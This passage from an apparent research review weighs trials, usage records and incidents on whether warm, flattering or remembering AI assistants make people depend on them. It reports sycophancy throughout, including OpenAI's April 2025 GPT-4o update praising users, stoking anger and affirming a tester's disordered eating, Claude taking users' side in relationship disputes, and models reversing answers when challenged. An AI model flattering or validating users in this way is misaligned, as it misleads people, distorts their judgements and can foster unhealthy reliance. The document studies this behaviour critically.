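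People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others. In the one-session trial, persona had no detectable effect a month later on whether people intended to seek AI companionship, so an experiment with one conversation would have missed an effect that appeared after twenty.

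After four weeks, the warm and cold groups had the same emotional health, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, and their loneliness and social ties did not differ detectably. These margins were narrow enough for the trial to detect even a fairly small benefit or harm. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm assistant, but this effect also shrank over the month.

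People who spent the month on personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the assistant more, by 8.6 points, which is three times the effect of persona. People may therefore come to depend on an assistant mainly because of what they discuss with it. However, the personal-topic group's emotional health was no worse than that of people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that such conversations may replace something more beneficial rather than do direct harm.

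Most effects peaked at +0.5 and were weaker at +1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. An assistant that claimed to have lived a life may have put people off. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, to see how ordinary products compared with these doses. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of +0.28, a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to +0.5. This median counts each model equally, however many people used it, so it does not describe the average conversation.

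### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide a minority who respond differently, so Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in how much each participant liked the assistant and in their sadness at the end of the week. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%, while for 14% liking rose and sadness fell. The remaining 23% came to like the assistant less but felt sadder to leave it, which the researchers counted as a signal of dependency.

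The published odds ratio implies that about 25% of people with a warm assistant showed this pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. Epidemiologists express such a gap as the number needed to harm:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{warm}} - p_{\text{cold}}} \approx \frac{1}{0.043} \approx 23$$

Of 23 people using a warm assistant, about six would show the pattern, and about five of those would have shown it with a cold one too. The figure therefore means one extra case per 23 people, not that one user in 23 becomes dependent. The researchers estimated one extra case per 11 people when they compared people who discussed personal topics with a warm assistant and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

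The pattern also falls far short of addiction, since it includes anyone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly. Sadness rose on average in every group, so many people whose liking fell would have fit the pattern. Warm assistants also started out more appealing, which left more room for liking to fall. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk and got a p-value of 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

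### How users respond to being remembered

Half of the participants had an assistant with memory. After each session, GPT-4o wrote a summary of facts about the user, her preferences and feelings, and any advice the assistant had given. The assistant received these summaries before later sessions, with an instruction to use them.

When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave it an average of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, or on their wellbeing. It changed the friend rating by 3.0 points, about a fifth of the effect of persona, and made AI seem slightly more conscious. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm persona may create an illusion of memory. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a warm version thought it was more tailored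 to them than those with a cold version did.

A team at Google DeepMind focused its trial mainly on memory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. The third group's chatbot had no information about them. Both personalised chatbots also had instructions on how to use this information.

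People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but memory made no difference. The average closeness scores were 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither. Memory also had no detectable effect on how comfortable people were asking a chatbot for advice, or on whether they regretted what they had shared.

To measure overreliance, Akbulut and colleagues had the chatbot suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting workable ideas. Participants whose chatbot remembered them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. They accepted slightly more of the workable ones, but accepting a good suggestion is not overreliance, and the result came from an exploratory analysis.

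People may have told a chatbot with memory more about themselves. They did not report sharing more, but a count of personal details in their messages averaged 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without it. The difference could be due to chance, although the count also grew faster over the week with memory. Some of the extra details may have been replies to the chatbot's remarks, since mentioning yesterday's quarrel invites an update on it.

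In the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, but it had been instructed to personalise, which may have made its replies less persuasive. Jain and colleagues suspected that the same kind of instruction made models more agreeable, so an experiment on memory needs a group whose assistant is told to personalise but given no information about the user.

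After the trial, people whose chatbot had memory also approved slightly less of seeking advice from chatbots than people whose chatbot had none. They may have found the memory intrusive, but this finding was also exploratory. Over the five days, people in both groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while people whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not. Memory is unlikely to be the cause, since the decline also occurred in the group without it. The trial cannot show that the conversations caused the decline, because every group used a chatbot.

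These results count against the idea that people grow attached to an assistant simply because it remembers them. They do not rule out small effects, since Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations and recruited somewhat fewer people than they wanted. The assistants also had little to remember. By the last session, the chatbot could draw on four earlier conversations and the assistant in the British trial on about nineteen short ones, whereas a product may hold years of messages, along with the user's files and email. Memory could also matter by changing what the assistant says, because it can make a model more agreeable.

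### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one were part of a series of five studies with 3,075 people. In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. They wanted much more emotional support and reassurance about their worth from people than from AI, but about as much information from either. The flattering chatbot was better than the neutral one at providing this emotional support and reassurance.

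The fourth study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it. The researchers chose topics where the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Flattery is more likely to do harm in these cases than in a typical request. The chatbot forgot everything after each conversation, so memory could not have affected the results.

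Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends or family. Those with the flattering chatbot still preferred other people, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than that of participants with the neutral chatbot. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. Of the kinds of dependence that assistants might cause, this shift is closest to preferring the system to people as a source of advice.

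It was the only one of the four main outcomes that changed. People who had been flattered felt as well understood by others as the neutral group did, and were as willing to admit that they might be wrong. They did not rate themselves further above the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after a single conversation about politics. They were also no more certain of their views than the neutral group.

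However, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to look at satisfaction but listed it as exploratory, so this result needs repeating. The time the flattered group spent with other people did not change relative to the neutral group. If the effect is real, the woman would see her sister as often as before but enjoy it slightly less.

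The researchers think people judge their friends against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by others than by the chatbot. In the flattered group the gap was 0.13, and a statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. In a similar analysis, feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the shift in advice-seeking, finding it helpful for 48%, and feeling good after using it for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. They are also based on correlations, because the researchers randomized which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt.

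The group without a chatbot can't be used to tell whether flattery made people less satisfied or neutral conversations made them more satisfied, because its members answered only the first and last surveys, while the questions about advice and satisfaction were asked weekly. As in the *Science* experiments, the results show only a difference between two chatbots.

People in the American trial felt more understood as the weeks went by, especially by the flattering chatbot, whereas people in the British trial felt less understood. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say why the results differed. The American chatbots kept no memories, so people can evidently feel increasingly understood by an assistant that does not remember them.

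In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots and chose the one they would most like to go on talking to. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary assistant in their study already flattered people, while the neutral chatbot here did not.

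### Heavy users in a trial by MIT and OpenAI

Assigned conditions mattered least in a four-week trial from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person a day.

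None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This may not contradict the British results, even though an engaging voice is part of a persona. With only about 330 people for each kind of voice or text, the trial could detect differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but not much smaller ones. Many of the effects that Kirk and colleagues found were no larger than that, and their study compared a warm assistant with a cold one, which is a bigger contrast than between two voices.

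People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted it more and felt drawn to it were also more emotionally dependent on it. The study did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have turned to it more, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or both. Fang and colleagues state on their first page that four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The company had an interest in the results, but the finding about heavy users does not make its product look good.

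*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial in which American college students tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI coach called Sunnie. Conversations with the coach lead into short exercises based on wellbeing research. Because Flourish combines a persona, personalisation and exercises, the trial cannot separate their effects. The app's purpose also differs from that of a general assistant that someone happens to ask about a wedding.

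### Comparing the sizes

The trials used different scales, but standard deviations give a rough common measure. For the British trial, these can be estimated from the published confidence intervals:

| Trial | What chance varied | Outcome | Approximate effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warm or cold persona | Seeing the assistant as a friend | 0.5 |
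| | | Feeling understood by it | 0.4 |
| | | Intending to seek AI companionship | 0.2 |
| | | Relying on it | 0.1 |
| | Memory | Seeing the assistant as a friend | 0.1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Flattering or neutral replies | Smaller preference for people as advisers | 0.19 |
| | | Lower satisfaction with social life | 0.20 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, five days | Memory | Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 |
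| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Voice and type of conversation | Emotional dependence | None detected |

If sadness at the end of the week varied between people about as much as the friend rating did, persona raised it by about 0.2 standard deviations. The larger effects are on how people see the assistant, and the smaller ones are on what they want from it or do with it. An effect of 0.2 is hard to notice in one person. If satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. Across hundreds of millions of users, a shift that small could matter, but only if it lasts beyond a few weeks of paid conversations.

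None of these trials compared an assistant with a calculator or a search engine. The closest substitute is the cold, formal assistant in the British trial, and people grew fonder of it over the month and sadder at the end of each week, so some attachment may come from using anything helpful every day. Kirk and colleagues mention a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. Researchers could measure how much a conversational assistant adds by having another group look up the same personal topics on a search engine every weekday for a month, then telling them they were about to lose access to it and asking how sad they were.

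## Usage records, surveys and incidents

Participants in the trials talked to an assistant because researchers paid them to. Company records, surveys and incidents cover people who chose to use one, so they can show how many seek personal advice or grow attached to the assistant. They seldom show the cause, because people who confide in an assistant may differ from other people in many ways.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

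On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company relied too much on short-term feedback, and as a result the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score an answer on whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The weights given to these signals shape what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early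 assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer about the wedding one point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. The candid answer wins by 0.4 points if the ratings make up 20% of the total score, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points if they make up 40%.

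The updated model praised users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. This was a deliberate test, so it doesn't show how often the model did such things.

OpenAI's checks before release had given little warning. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

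The company watched the new version for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test future models for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if users liked the model. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

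OpenAI said it had seen cases in which a user's stored memories worsened the effects of sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. It published no examples or figures. Its statement is consistent with tests by Jain and colleagues, in which the effect of a stored profile varied widely between models.

An outside critic, in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and pointed to a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Some of these cases began before the update, and nobody knew how common they were.

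The episode shows that users' approval can lead a developer to release a more flattering product, as the experiments on people's preferences had suggested. A search company that judges a new ranking by clicks could make a similar mistake, but a calculator company is less likely to because its users want the correct total. The episode doesn't show how much dependence the flattery caused, or which change was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on users' wellbeing.

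Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o probably removed only the excess flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found the model highly approving in tests that ran into August. Users complained within days about the most obvious flattery but had tolerated a good deal of it before.

### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

Users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, however, describes GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

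*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) summarises an analysis of 137,154 posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. Signs of emotional dependence, such as seeking psychological support from ChatGPT, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out. At least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5 showed emotional engagement. The researchers contrast this with OpenAI's own estimate of 1.9%, but that figure measures how common emotional use of ChatGPT is. A small group of attached users could write a large share of the complaints after losing a model they are fond of. Many of the other complaints may have been about ordinary matters, such as answer quality.

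A loss of flattery may not explain why people were upset when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, because Cheng and colleagues found GPT-5 no less approving when they tested both models on requests for advice. Lost memories are also an unlikely cause, since users presumably kept their accounts and saved information. GPT-4o's persona remains a plausible explanation, as do habit and any tasks that GPT-5 did worse.

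Losing a calculator is unlike losing an assistant, because any other calculator gives the same answers. Someone who lost a familiar search engine would be annoyed and might miss its layout, but a rival would find many of the same pages. A new assistant can be more accurate than the old one and still disappoint a user who liked the old one's manner. Losing an assistant might be more like losing a radio presenter or a television series, which people also miss for their character. The protests therefore suggest that assistants differ from calculators and search engines, but not that the attachment is entirely new. The protests came from people who cared enough to write, so they cannot show how the typical user felt.

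### How many people ask for personal advice

Surveys suggest that many people use chatbots much as they use search engines. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information and about 10% for emotional support. Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

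In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that 12% of American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from chatbots. They surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Pew in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Far more had used chatbots to search for information (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%). Since 64% used chatbots at all, that 12% is about a fifth of chatbot users.

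Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey, by the Rithm Project, in which 18% of teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support". Different wording could explain the higher figure. Pew's question covers both emotional support and advice, so it could count both a teenager who once asked how to word an apology and one who confides in a chatbot every night. None of these figures measures whether anyone would be distressed without the chatbot.

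Among teenagers who expected AI to harm society, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity. Parents once had similar worries about calculators.

Studies of conversation records differ widely on how common advice is. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports an analysis by OpenAI and a Harvard economist in which guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations and information-seeking 21.3%. On Claude, guidance made up only about 6%, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic counted only people who asked what they should do in their personal lives, which is probably a much narrower category than OpenAI's. Gholami and colleagues recorded volunteers' conversations with several assistants. They classed about two thirds of the conversations as requests for information, and only about 1% of those requests as advisory. These figures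 depend so much on definitions, and on whose conversations the researchers had, that none can represent all assistants.

### Signs of attachment to ChatGPT

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The company looked for signs of heightened attachment, such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% would be roughly 1.2 million people.

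Such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose one user in a thousand is attached in this way, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 0.19% of all users, and slightly more than half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change significantly. The detector could also miss people who would be distressed without ChatGPT but never write anything that reveals it. And a weekly figure doesn't show how many people become attached over a year.

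OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses to users' emotional reliance by about 80% in ordinary use. Clinicians rated 507 responses from difficult conversations and found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Both results measure the model's replies against standards that OpenAI set with its advisers, so they do not show that fewer users became attached.

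OpenAI had begun to study the subject with the MIT Media Lab, whose *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* defines affective use as use that involves emotional engagement. Besides running the four-week trial, the researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, and sometimes included pet names for ChatGPT or discussions of whether it was conscious. As in the trial, these findings do not show whether heavy use was a cause or a result.

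### Flattery in Claude's advice

Anthropic's study is based on a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Limiting the sample to unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and an automatic classifier identified roughly 38,000 of them as requests for personal guidance. Over half of these were about health or careers, 12% were about relationships and 11% were about money.

Another classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked for sycophancy based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after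 hearing only the user's side, as it might with the woman and her brother.

These rates are far below Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rates, but the two measures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's rate includes every guidance conversation, with or without a clear verdict, and counts only approval that the classifier labeled excessive. Anthropic used its own model to evaluate its own product and checked only a small subset of the results by hand. A classifier with Claude's habits might miss some of them.

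Anthropic also found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. The rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations is 16 percentage points above the overall rate. If pushback doubled the rate equally in every domain, its greater frequency in relationship conversations would explain only about half a point of that gap. Most of the gap must then come from something else, such as one-sided accounts of a quarrel, unless pushback affects Claude much more strongly in these conversations.

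Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships, then used those conversations to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, to respond better. To test the models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Other changes between the models may have contributed, since Anthropic did not train a version without the artificial conversations.

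Knowing more about a user can make a model's answer more candid. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7 drew on that conversation and not on stored memory, but a model could use memory in the same way, for example to remind the woman that she had once regretted missing another family event.

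In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, family, professionals or websites, though the rest may have had support they did not mention. Some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford professional help. Anthropic could not tell whom people would have asked otherwise, or whether Claude had changed their minds, so its records do not show how often Claude replaced a better adviser.

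### When an assistant takes over a judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool and automatic classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could reduce people's control over their own lives by leading users to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or let it decide on actions that express the users' values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

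This definition separates a harm critics associate with assistants from the one people feared from calculators. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill does not necessarily disempower anyone, as with someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By the same reasoning, a person who does all her sums on a calculator can still live by her own values, but someone who can no longer decide whether she owes her brother an apology without asking an assistant has lost something more central. A search engine could still disempower someone by supplying false information, and an advice column could do so by encouraging them to hand over moral judgements.

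The classifiers found a severe risk of false belief in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the severe forms of the other two problems were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of the far more common conversations about software. Asking once whether she had been wrong to miss the wedding would probably count as mild at most. A moderate case would involve someone regularly relying on the assistant to tell right from wrong.

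When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so through sycophantic validation, and the beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. For example, it might agree with a user that their partner was clearly a narcissist. In most of the patterns, the problem grew during the conversation as users asked for more confirmation and built on Claude's answers.

These rates measure a risk of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, that they had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. The true rates could be higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. But the classifiers also make mistakes. Over 95% of their ratings were within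 one level of a human's, which is a loose test of agreement on a four-level scale.

Rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. OpenAI's April update suggests what can happen if a developer trains on such ratings. The share of rated conversations with such a risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different kinds of people may have begun to leave ratings. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a friend or an online forum would have led the same people astray less often.

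### Browsing after people adopt an assistant

If assistants were replacing other sources of information, people who began using them should visit fewer websites. Gholami and colleagues tested this with records from comScore, a company that tracks the browsing of a panel of Americans. They identified 4,394 people who began using a language model regularly between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared changes in their browsing with changes among people who had not yet begun.

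After adopting a model, people visited a larger number of different websites each week. The increase shrank over time but lasted for several weeks. Their visits to search engines rose briefly and then declined, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether they eventually searched less than before.

The researchers also analysed browsing records from 226 people who had installed tracking software in their browsers from May 2025 onwards. Among those who used language models, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved one. Sessions that combined a model with a search engine covered about 21 websites on average, compared with 17 for search-only sessions and about 6 for model-only sessions. Much of this gap came from differences in session length. After adjusting for length and for differences between people, combined sessions covered about two more sites than search-only sessions, and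 model-only sessions did not cover detectably fewer than search-only sessions.

People may have started using a model because they had a large task, such as planning a move, that would have taken them to more websites anyway. The comScore records also end in 2024, before ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. They are evidence against the idea that assistants quickly cut people off from the rest of the web, but they show little about personal advice. The woman could visit twenty websites about holidays without visiting any that would help her see her brother's side, and her browsing records wouldn't show whether she rang her sister.

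### Users who notice and resist

Some users notice the flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on r/ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. They found this material with 73 search terms related to flattery, read it for recurring themes and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

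Users had devised their own tests. One proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported all of them. Others pretended to be someone else, gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they reworded a question. They also had ways of reducing the flattery or its effects. Noshin and colleagues did not test whether these work, but the experiments on models and people suggest what each might achieve:

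| What users do | What it may reduce | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, without hinting at the answer they want | Slant from the wording | Slant from a stored profile or from training |
| Tell the assistant to challenge them | Automatic approval | Automatic criticism in its place |
| Skip over the compliments | Irritation and wasted time | One-sided facts in the rest of the answer |
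| Ask another company's assistant | Flattery peculiar to one model | Flattery common to several models |
| Stop discussing personal matters with AI | Flattery about their own conduct | Agreement with mistaken assumptions in other tasks |

About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions or prompts to reduce flattery. About 10% expressed positive emotions about flattery or similar behaviour, slightly more than expressed serious concerns, and about 1.4% mentioned addiction. These shares are very rough. The search terms included ordinary words such as "conversation" and "letter", so some of the material probably had little to do with flattery, and a word list can easily misclassify sarcasm.

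Some users knew that ChatGPT was flattering them and wanted the flattery. They included people dealing with trauma or isolation, and some compared its support to a therapist's acceptance of a client. When an article described a woman whom ChatGPT had supported through a divorce without ever challenging her, one user replied that this seemed to be exactly what she needed. Such users know they are getting comfort rather than an impartial judgment, but they could still come to depend on the comfort.

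These discussions are evidence against seeing users as passive victims. But people who never notice the flattery have no reason to write about it, so the posts cannot show how many users resist. Reddit's users are also younger and more comfortable with technology than most people. And Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with warning labels suggests that spotting flattery may not be enough to resist it.

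Some people recognise the flattery only after they have relied on it. ChatGPT's praise convinced one user that a project would succeed, but the user then learned from other people's complaints that the model tended to please its users. The user lost all motivation, abandoned the project, and no longer knew which of ChatGPT's judgements to believe.
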